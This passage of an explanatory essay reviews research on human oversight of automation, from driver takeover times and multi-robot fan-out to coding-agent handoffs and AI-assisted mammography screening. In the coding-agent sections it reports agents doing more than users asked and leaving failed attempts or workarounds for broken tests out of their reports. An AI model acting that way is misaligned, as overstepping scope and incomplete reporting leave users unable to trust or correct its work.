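Telling operators to pay closer attention doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so that operators don't notice it until it is out of control. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as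 well.

Frequent problems keep operators in practice, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

### How quickly drivers respond

Takeover time runs from a warning or a dangerous event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

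The table shows how takeover times differed between conditions within the same study. Figures marked with an asterisk come from five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the driver has to act | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer* |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds longer* |
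| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Driver can anticipate the warning | 0.54 seconds shorter* |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Warning by sound instead of only by sight | 1.41 seconds shorter* |

A long takeover time does not always mean that a driver struggled. The longest average, about 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Across all the studies, drivers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to.

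Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82. A warning that gives the average driver enough time may therefore still come too late for slower drivers.

### From first response to steady control

A driver who has touched the brake or the wheel may not yet be driving well. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues studied this with 37 drivers in a University of Leeds simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway. On one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and on another it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds.

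Drivers took about 10 seconds to resume control. They then made a burst of steering corrections, and their steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. At 70 miles per hour, the simulator's default speed, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds. The 2.72-second and 40-second figures come from different experiments, and most drivers in Merat's study had no emergency to react to when the automation switched off. Still, a measure that stops at the driver's first response leaves out most of the time it takes to recover.

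Drivers steered more steadily and kept their eyes on the road more consistently when the automation switched off at regular times. Predictability may have helped, but the comparison can't prove it because, on the other drive, the automation switched off only when drivers were already distracted.

During those seconds, drivers are rebuilding their situation awareness, or knowledge of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In an early experiment on the loss of this awareness, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. They had probably lost awareness because they received the system's answers passively instead of working them out. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

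This is a problem for anyone who delegates a long task. An agent saves its user the most labour when she stops following the details, but she needs those details when she has to take over.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. While the system ran normally, more automation went with better performance and less work for the operator. When the automation failed, however, people who had been using more of it did worse. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

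The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when people had to do the task by hand after a failure. These correlations measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were. The pattern was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In medicine, for example, software that only suggests a diagnosis is on one side of that line, and software that also selects the treatment is on the other. Coding agents go further, because they choose an approach and carry it out.

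Most of the experiments used students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator and did not find the same trade-off. The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and their performance during failures did not get measurably worse.

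Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The fault was in the plant's pressure relief system, while the automation that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether crews knew which readings were important, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to complex work by experts.

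The distinction between a fault in the plant and a fault in the automation also matters for AI agents. An agent that helps an engineer investigate a broken website may improve her understanding, as the automation seems to have done for the nuclear crews. If the agent broke the website while she was doing something else, her situation is more like that of the people in the meta-analysis.

Partial automation also does not always reduce the effort of routine work. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found mental workload to be about the same with partial automation as with manual driving.

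### What changes at a desk

Most office work can wait. If an agent gets stuck on a spreadsheet, its user can pause it and later spend an hour reading what it did. A driver can't pause traffic, though some driverless cars can stop and ask a remote worker for help. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and observed that people are impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A programmer can therefore take much longer than a driver to regain situation awareness without causing harm, although she still has to spend that time. Repairing a live service during an outage is an exception, because every minute may affect customers.

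Mistakes in desk work are also often easy to reverse. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Developers were most likely to take over when an agent had done more than they asked (13.33% of those cases), probably because clicking "undo" was easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse.

Short interruptions can cause almost no disruption. In an experiment in *Souffleur* (2026), people talking to an AI by voice left the conversation for 60 to 74 seconds. Those who resumed typically did so about three seconds after the interruption ended, and in 38 of 39 conversations they returned to the same topic. Seven participants ended the conversation instead. But the conversation had not continued without them, whereas someone who returns to an agent after a day finds work she has never seen.

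Developers don't watch agents continuously, just as plant operators didn't continuously watch their displays. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers noticed some problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. On long or complex tasks, they missed subtle errors when they relied on quick scans of the agent's work. One developer also found that an agent often failed to get back on track even after he gave it the right context. When that happens, the user may have to start again or finish the task by hand.

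Many developers want planned handoffs. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in, cited by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A well-timed question from the agent could prevent some of those interventions, and answering it is usually easier than fixing the results of a wrong guess.

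Loss of skill could matter as much for office workers as for plant operators. A programmer who delegates all routine debugging gets less practice for the rare bug that her agent can't solve. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Programmers could write some code themselves, but that would use up part of the time AI saves. Reading and correcting an agent's code may preserve some of these skills, so Bainbridge's argument doesn't show how much skill programmers would lose.

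### Picking up an agent's unfinished work

Unlike a car that hands back control in the middle of a bend, an agent can write a summary for whoever takes over. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested how much such notes help. They interrupted an AI agent partway through 75 programming tasks and had other agents continue from the same files. Some successors received only the files and the original task. Others also received a full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary or structured notes.

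Given only the files, a Qwen agent that took over work started by another Qwen agent typically needed 99 steps. Each action by the agent counts as a step, and so does each result it gets back.

| What the successor received | Typical number of steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

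The summary and the structured notes therefore cut the work of taking over nearly in half. Two other successor models needed 20% to 33% fewer steps with notes. The gains in tasks solved were less consistent. Taking over without notes took the most work when the first agent had seen a test fail and had started to respond, because the files alone don't show what it tested or why it made its latest change.

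The successors in this experiment were AI agents, which can read a log much faster than people can. The typical log added about 80,000 characters to what the successor had to read. At six characters per word and 250 words a minute, a person would need almost an hour to read the log, compared with about two minutes for the notes. The tasks take people between 15 minutes and four hours, so reading the whole log could take longer than doing a short task from scratch.

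Short notes leave things out, however. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a reader could recover 52.0% of the facts about the state of a task from agents' reports to their users, 73.6% from everything shown in the terminal (the text window in which the agent works), and 92.7% from the full record. An agent may be able to answer a question about a failed attempt or a workaround, but its user won't know to ask if the report doesn't mention it.

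The user of an agent is in a similar position to Bainbridge's operator, who could not see a fault because the control system was compensating for it. If an agent works around a broken test without reporting it, the user may not discover the problem until much more work depends on the workaround. Not every omission matters, though, and a report that included everything would be as long as the log.

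*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who used written records to recover their understanding after stepping away. One recommended a document that explains what the code should do but not how it works. Others turned repeated corrections into automatic checks or a running list of the agent's mistakes, so they would not have to step in for the same reason again. Writing these documents takes time, but they can save time on many later tasks.

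*Omo* (2026) proposes an experiment, still at the planning stage, that would most directly measure the effort people need to resume work after an agent has acted on it. Participants would leave several small projects and return after a short break and again the next day. In the meantime, an agent would have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. To pass, participants would have to recall the task's goal, describe what has changed and give the agent a sensible next instruction. Someone who quickly typed "continue" without understanding the work would fail, so passing is closer to regaining steady control of a car than to touching the wheel.

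### Rarer interventions that each take longer

As agents work for longer without help, people step in less often but have more unfamiliar work to understand each time. This is true even if failures don't get more complicated as AI improves, though Kwa expects they will.

Suppose an agent does work that would take a person $W$ hours by hand, and someone steps in after every $R$ hours' worth of it. Each time, she spends $a$ minutes dealing with the problem and $c$ minutes catching up on each hour's worth of work since she last looked. Her total time in minutes is

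$$T = \frac{W}{R}(a + cR) = \frac{aW}{R} + cW$$

Longer runs reduce the time spent dealing with problems but not the time spent catching up. The table uses 40 hours of work, with five minutes to deal with each problem and three minutes to catch up on each hour of work. For comparison, one column uses eight minutes for every intervention, however long the run. The numbers are illustrative.

| Work between interventions | Number of interventions | Total time if each takes 8 minutes | Total time if catching up takes longer after longer runs |
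|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 320 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 4 hours | 10 | 80 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 8 hours | 5 | 40 minutes | 145 minutes |
| 40 hours | 1 | 8 minutes | 125 minutes |

In the last column, the number of interventions falls by a factor of 40, but human time falls only by a factor of about 2.6. Good notes save a larger share of human time as runs get longer. If they halve the time spent catching up, they save 60 minutes in every row of that column, which is 19% of the total with hourly interventions and 48% with a single intervention.

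The example suggests that, once runs are already long, making them longer saves little more human time unless people also catch up faster. Speedups could still be large despite the time spent on handoffs. Even 125 minutes is only about a nineteenth of the 40 hours the work would take by hand, though that figure leaves out writing the original instructions and checking the finished result.

The human time needed could even rise if the rare failures are hard enough to fix. If the one problem in 40 hours of work takes an eight-hour day to understand and fix, it takes more time than 40 short interventions would have. The user can often avoid this by going back to an earlier version and letting the agent try again, which takes little of her time if the second attempt works. She can also check in before anything goes wrong. In the example, stepping in after every eight hours of work takes only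 20 minutes more in total than waiting until the end, and she never has more than a day's work to fix or discard.

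## One operator supervising many machines

A user can start a second agent while the first one works. Her output then depends on both how many agents she can keep busy and how much time each one saves her. Robotics researchers faced this problem long before coding agents existed, because a robot that can act alone for a while frees its operator to direct other robots.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

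*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time before an unattended robot's performance drops below a chosen threshold. The same robot therefore has a shorter neglect time when its work has to meet a higher standard. Interaction time is how long a person needs to set the robot going again.

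Suppose a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. During those 10 minutes its operator can attend to two other robots, so she can manage three in all. This number is her fan-out. If $N$ is the neglect time and $I$ is the interaction time, it is

$$F = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

The ratio is the number of other robots she can help while the first one works, and the 1 is the first robot. The formula assumes the robots are identical and don't depend on one another.

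If better software raises the neglect time from 10 minutes to 40 and the interaction time stays at 5, fan-out rises from 3 to 9. If the interaction time also grows, to 20 minutes, fan-out stays at 3. Each robot then works four times as long without help, but the operator can't supervise more robots.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, warn that the time a robot can run alone and the time its operator spends on it can rise together. For example, a robot that takes instructions in formal logic might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. They also divide interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. They expect understanding the situation to be the main limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can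 operate at once, however capable robots become. For someone using a coding agent, the equivalent step is catching up on its work.

### More capable robots in a maze

Interaction time doesn't always grow. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had eight people race to find 10 targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle and the most capable planned a path around nearby obstacles, but both had the same controls.

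The most capable robots stayed active 3.3 times as long after each command, and fan-out rose from 1.46 to 5.11, while the estimated effort per interaction barely changed. This result is close to the favourable case in the example, probably because people could see on a map where each robot was and what was blocking it. When the maze was too big for the screen and people had to scroll, the effort per interaction with the most capable robots rose by 26% and their fan-out fell to 3.97.

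A higher fan-out does not always mean more output, however. Olsen and Wood also varied the speed of a robot that bounced off obstacles. People kept an average of 4.44 robots moving at the lowest speed and 1.62 at the highest, which was five times as fast. Fan-out was higher at the lowest speed because slow robots take longer to run into something. But the fast robots covered about 80% more ground in total, calculated by multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed.

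### Machines that wait for help

The formula also assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator becomes free. In practice several may need it at once, and she may not notice that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both delays to the formula:

$$F = \frac{N}{I + D} + 1$$

$D$ is the time a machine waits before the operator starts to help it. With a neglect time of 40 minutes and an interaction time of 5 minutes, a 5-minute delay cuts fan-out from 9 to 5.

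Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones that had to reach and attack a series of targets. Delays averaged 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem and 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Including both kinds of delay cut the calculated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

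Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain, but the result suggests that a tool for managing several machines can itself take up the operator's attention.

Robots can spend time waiting for help even when the operator notices every problem immediately. Suppose she supervises nine robots with the same average times of 40 and five minutes, but the actual times vary randomly. In a standard queueing model, an average of 6.6 robots are then working instead of eight, and a robot that needs help waits more than nine minutes on average. The operator is busy 83% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of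 the time. In this model, she could supervise at most seven robots and stay below that level.

### How many robots people managed

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) tested whether such formulas predict what people can do. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out. For each object, the person also had to find a city on a map, a stand-in for work such as identifying something in a video.

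The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. People with six or eight robots also left more robots behind in the maze, so the best team size was between four and six. The larger teams collected only about three more objects than the teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze.

None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently gave the right team size. The simple formula came close only when they used measurements from teams of six or eight robots, because neglect time depended on team size. People with few robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, while people with many let the robots finish them. Robots in larger teams also made longer trips. Adding delays to the formula made its predictions more consistent but too low.

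Neglect time depends partly on the operator. Someone who runs a single coding agent may interrupt it often because she has nothing else to do. In that case, how often she interrupts it is a poor measure of how long she could have left it alone.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have a much higher ratio of machines to people than any of these experiments. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 taxis, or about 43 taxis per person.

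Together, those taxis drove more than four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 were moving at any given time, or 23 per remote staff member on duty. Waymo also provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of remote staff time, including time spent waiting for requests. At the same assumed speed, a human driver would have spent about 40 minutes per ride, including the empty driving between rides. These figures leave out Waymo's mechanics, cleaners and other workers, but they still show that automation can remove nearly all the human time a task once required.

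Such a ratio is possible only if a vehicle can wait safely for an answer. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that an unanswered request should not affect safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo also wrote to Markey, explaining that its staff do not watch the cars. A car requests advice in ambiguous situations but keeps driving itself, and it usually resolves the question before anyone replies. When a person does help, the exchange typically lasts seconds. A specialised team handles collisions and calls from the police.

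Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. A person driving one car can't help another, so the company could not maintain a high ratio of cars to staff if its cars often needed remote driving.

Waymo's staff also work as a pool, so any available person with the right training can take the next request. This greatly reduces waiting. Suppose requests arrive at random and take 30 seconds on average to handle. If one person handles them and is busy 70% of the time, cars wait 70 seconds on average. If ten people share ten times as many requests, cars wait about two seconds on average. Companies also need some spare capacity. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff or makes fewer taxis available. In simulations, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that people who supervise robots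 may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

Nobody outside these companies can calculate their vehicles' neglect time. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo says only that its cars make far fewer requests per mile than they used to. Its staffing does set a rough limit on how many requests they can make. If each request took 30 seconds of a person's time, staff could answer at most three or four per ride.

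A high ratio also doesn't mean the advice is good. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo taxi illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

### Several coding agents at once

The evidence on coding agents is much thinner. Deng studied transcripts from seven METR staff. Six averaged little more than one agent at a time and the seventh averaged more than two, which resembles the fan-out of the simpler robots in Olsen and Wood's maze. These numbers may understate how many agents people could supervise, because METR observed ordinary work and did not ask anyone to run as many as possible.

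The person who ran the most agents also saved the most time, but the number of agents probably explains only part of his saving. He ran about twice as many agents as his colleagues, while his estimated time saving was more than five times the lowest. His detailed planning may have reduced the attention each agent needed, and his work may also have suited agents better.

METR's ten-minute periods are too coarse to show how long each interaction took, and developers who run several agents also find it hard to time any one task. How much time people lose when switching between agents is therefore largely unknown. Cummings and Mitchell had a similar problem with drones, because their software recorded which drone a person was working on but not when that person had understood its situation.

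Agents working on the same project can also get in each other's way. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner of the maze, fan-out was low because there was no room to get many of them moving. Spreading the robots around the edge solved the problem. A programmer can give her agents separate parts of a program, but some projects don't divide easily, and she has to make sure the parts work together afterwards.

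### How far the comparison holds

The fan-out formula applies to coding agents, but the numbers from drones and taxis do not. A remote worker can often help a taxi by looking at the scene around the car. If a coding agent requests help with a database change six hours into a task, the answer may depend on everything it has done so far. A pool of people could handle simple requests, such as permission to install a common software package, but harder ones have to wait until the person who knows the project is free.

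A stopped robot is also easier to notice than a coding agent that has made a mistake and carried on. Failing to notice problems caused the most delay in the drone experiment, and it could cause even more with coding agents.

The earlier example of rarer interventions shows how fan-out might change as agents take on longer tasks. In that example, each intervention took five minutes, plus three minutes of catching up for every hour the agent's work would have taken a person. Suppose the agent also works five times as fast as a person, so it does an hour's worth of work in 12 minutes.

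| Human work per run | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out | Human work completed per hour of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.5 | 7.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 96 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.3 | 16.6 hours |
| 40 hours | 480 minutes | 125 minutes | 4.8 | 19.2 hours |

Fan-out less than doubles when runs become 40 times as long, and it can never exceed 5. These figures leave out any time the user spends checking the finished work. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work by hand, fan-out is only 1.6 for one-hour runs and 1.8 for the longer ones, and the user completes at most four hours' worth of work per hour of supervision. That rate is within the range of time savings that METR estimated for its staff, but the inputs are illustrative and the match may be a coincidence.

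The example also shows why the number of agents is a poor measure of speedup. If the agent became twice as fast, fan-out for eight-hour runs without checking would fall from 4.3 to 2.7, because each agent would need attention sooner. With fewer agents, the user would still complete 16.6 hours' worth of work per hour of supervision, since each run would still take 29 minutes of her time.

### From a time horizon to a neglect time

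A time horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, whereas neglect time is elapsed machine time. To convert one into the other, researchers first need to know how fast the agent works. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours that works eight times as fast as a person would take two hours to attempt a task of that length, and half of those attempts would fail. With the slope used earlier ($\beta = 0.6$), the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, each of which it would attempt in 24 minutes.

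Even 24 minutes could be an overestimate, because an agent that fails may go wrong in the first few minutes and keep running long afterward. Researchers would have to record when its work stopped being useful and how long the user took to notice.

They would have to measure all this while people use the agents for their own work. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by placing a robot at random in a maze and timing how long it made progress. These times were consistently longer than the neglect times in actual use. People redirected robots before the robots reached dead ends, and gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust them with harder ones. METR also measures time horizons without a user, so a neglect time calculated from a horizon could be too long for the same reasons.

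Researchers need to measure interaction time separately, for both short and long runs, including the time people spend writing instructions, catching up, checking work and repairing it. Fan-out depends on whether this total grows as fast as neglect time. An experiment could give people different numbers of agents, as Crandall and Cummings did with robots, and enough separate tasks to keep all the agents busy. Counting the finished work that people accept, rather than the agents they have running, would show whether the additional agents made them more productive.

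## Breast cancer screening with AI readers

People working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern by combining the results of 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* An AI's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it.

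How people and AI divide the work can affect the speedup more than the AI's autonomous task horizon does. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with over 100,000 women, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer scan readings, because most scans no longer went to a second radiologist. They also found more cancers.

### When a person and an AI decide together

Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means the combination did better.

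| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

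The average loss of 0.23 is small. If results follow a bell curve, a typical result from the combination would beat about 41% of those from the better party alone.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as whether a review was fake. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, so the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Coding agents and writing assistants mostly create things, so the average loss is weaker evidence about them than about software that recommends a decision.

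In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to follow it. They cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% accurate on the birds. With the AI's help, they were 69% accurate on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% accurate on the birds, better than either alone.

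These results mostly concern quality, so they don't show that AI slows people down. But if a person's review makes an AI's answers worse, the time she spends on it is wasted. Her review may still be worthwhile if she catches rare but very harmful errors, a benefit that an average accuracy score can fail to reflect.

### Trusting AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience.

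People also make the opposite mistake of giving good advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. They measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the estimates also made them about 4% slower, adding roughly seven seconds to a 2.8-minute reading.

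The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since their answers moved closer to its estimates. To see how they used it, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of the radiologist's final belief:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \text{AI evidence} + d \times \log(\text{own odds})$$

The AI evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which the AI's estimate should change the odds of disease. Someone who correctly combined this evidence with their own view would have $b = d = 1$. The radiologists gave the AI evidence a weight of only $b = 0.26$, compared with $d = 0.88$ for their own view. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease, and the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 67%, but with these weights it rises only to 34%.

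Radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted much of the same evidence twice. As a result, the AI helped them when it was confident that a disease was absent but made them less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the AI handled some cases alone and radiologists handled the rest. For one common finding, the division with the fewest serious mistakes left radiologists with about half the cases, most of them without AI help. It would cut the cost of their time from about $10 a patient to $5.10, an almost twofold speedup, and make decisions more accurate. The same AI had slowed radiologists down when it only gave them advice.

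However, this calculation covers only one finding. A radiologist who has to check the same X-ray for other diseases still has to read it, so the AI would save her time only if it could rule those out too.

### The Swedish trial

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram in case one misses a cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard screening or screening with AI.

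*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which software called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were supposed to switch these marks on only after reading the scan themselves, which may have limited automation bias, but they could see the risk score from the start.

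The table combines their results with the final ones from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women recalled for more tests, per 1,000 | 19.4 | 20.9 |
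| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last round. They were the trial's main outcome because an increase could mean that screening with fewer radiologists misses more cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just inside the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling AI no worse.

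Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. Most of the additional invasive cancers in MASAI were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and detections of the least aggressive kind of early, non-invasive cancer did not increase. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so AI's effect on both is unknown.

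Evidence from other screening programmes is consistent with this. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites a non-randomised study in which using AI was associated with 34% fewer readings and a 17% higher detection rate.

### Where the saving came from

The rule for assigning radiologists explains almost all of the reduction in workload, without anyone having to read faster. If two people read a tenth of the scans and one person reads the rest, each scan gets 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The measured cut was 44.2%.

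The same software could save much more or nothing at all, depending on where a programme uses it. The table is based on the assumption that each reading takes as long as before, and it excludes the meetings where radiologists discuss difficult cases.

| Arrangement | Human readings per 100 scans | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists without AI | 200 | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists who both see the AI's advice | 200 | 1.0 |
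| Two radiologists, with AI as a third reader | 200 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist, and a second for the riskiest tenth | 110 | 1.8 |
| One radiologist, with AI as the second reader | 100 | 2.0 |

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which adding AI to the usual two radiologists gave better results than the radiologists alone. Both radiologists still read every scan, so the AI improved screening without reducing their work.

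MASAI counted readings instead of hours, so the time saved is uncertain. If AI slowed each reading by 4%, as it did for the chest X-rays, the saving would fall only from 44% to 42%. The saving would disappear if readings with AI took about 1.8 times as long as those without it.

As long as one person reads every scan, the speedup can't exceed a factor of two, however accurate the AI becomes. A newer version of Transpara might instead make the single reading safer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and a later version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would read falls from about 13% to 6.5%. The later version was no better at flagging interval cancers. The study suggests that the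 accuracy of such software on its own may have plateaued, and that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine it with radiologists.

A larger speedup would require the AI to clear some scans by itself. If it can do this safely, specialists would spend no time on those routine scans. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a study from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm in which AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. Sánchez describes a trial of another kind of screening, in which software that checks people with diabetes for eye damage met its targets for approval in the United States without a specialist reviewing its results.

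### What had to be in place first

The researchers could drop a reader safely only because they could find out what the remaining one missed. Laboratory reports showed whether a woman recalled for tests had cancer, a cancer registry helped the researchers identify the cases, and follow-up revealed the interval cancers. Much office work has no comparable record. A company may never learn whether a market analysis was wrong, because it can't see what would have happened if it had decided differently. Programmers have automatic tests, but code that passes them is often not ready to use.

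The MASAI trial also had to be large because missed cancers are rare. The rates in the final results correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, which were barely enough to rule out a 20% increase. A firm that processes 500 invoices a month would need almost 18 years to collect as many cases as MASAI. It would need far fewer if serious errors were more common or if it could accept a less precise answer. Most office tasks are also less uniform than mammograms, so a result for one task may not apply to another.

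The trial also needed approval, which the Swedish Ethical Review Authority gave without requiring written consent. Women could opt out, and 172 did. The researchers checked the results for the first 80,000 women to make sure that cancer detection had not fallen. Laws, clients or company rules may similarly require a particular person to approve office work. If a rule says two accountants must sign every payment, both must keep signing until someone changes the rule, even if an AI could check the payments perfectly.

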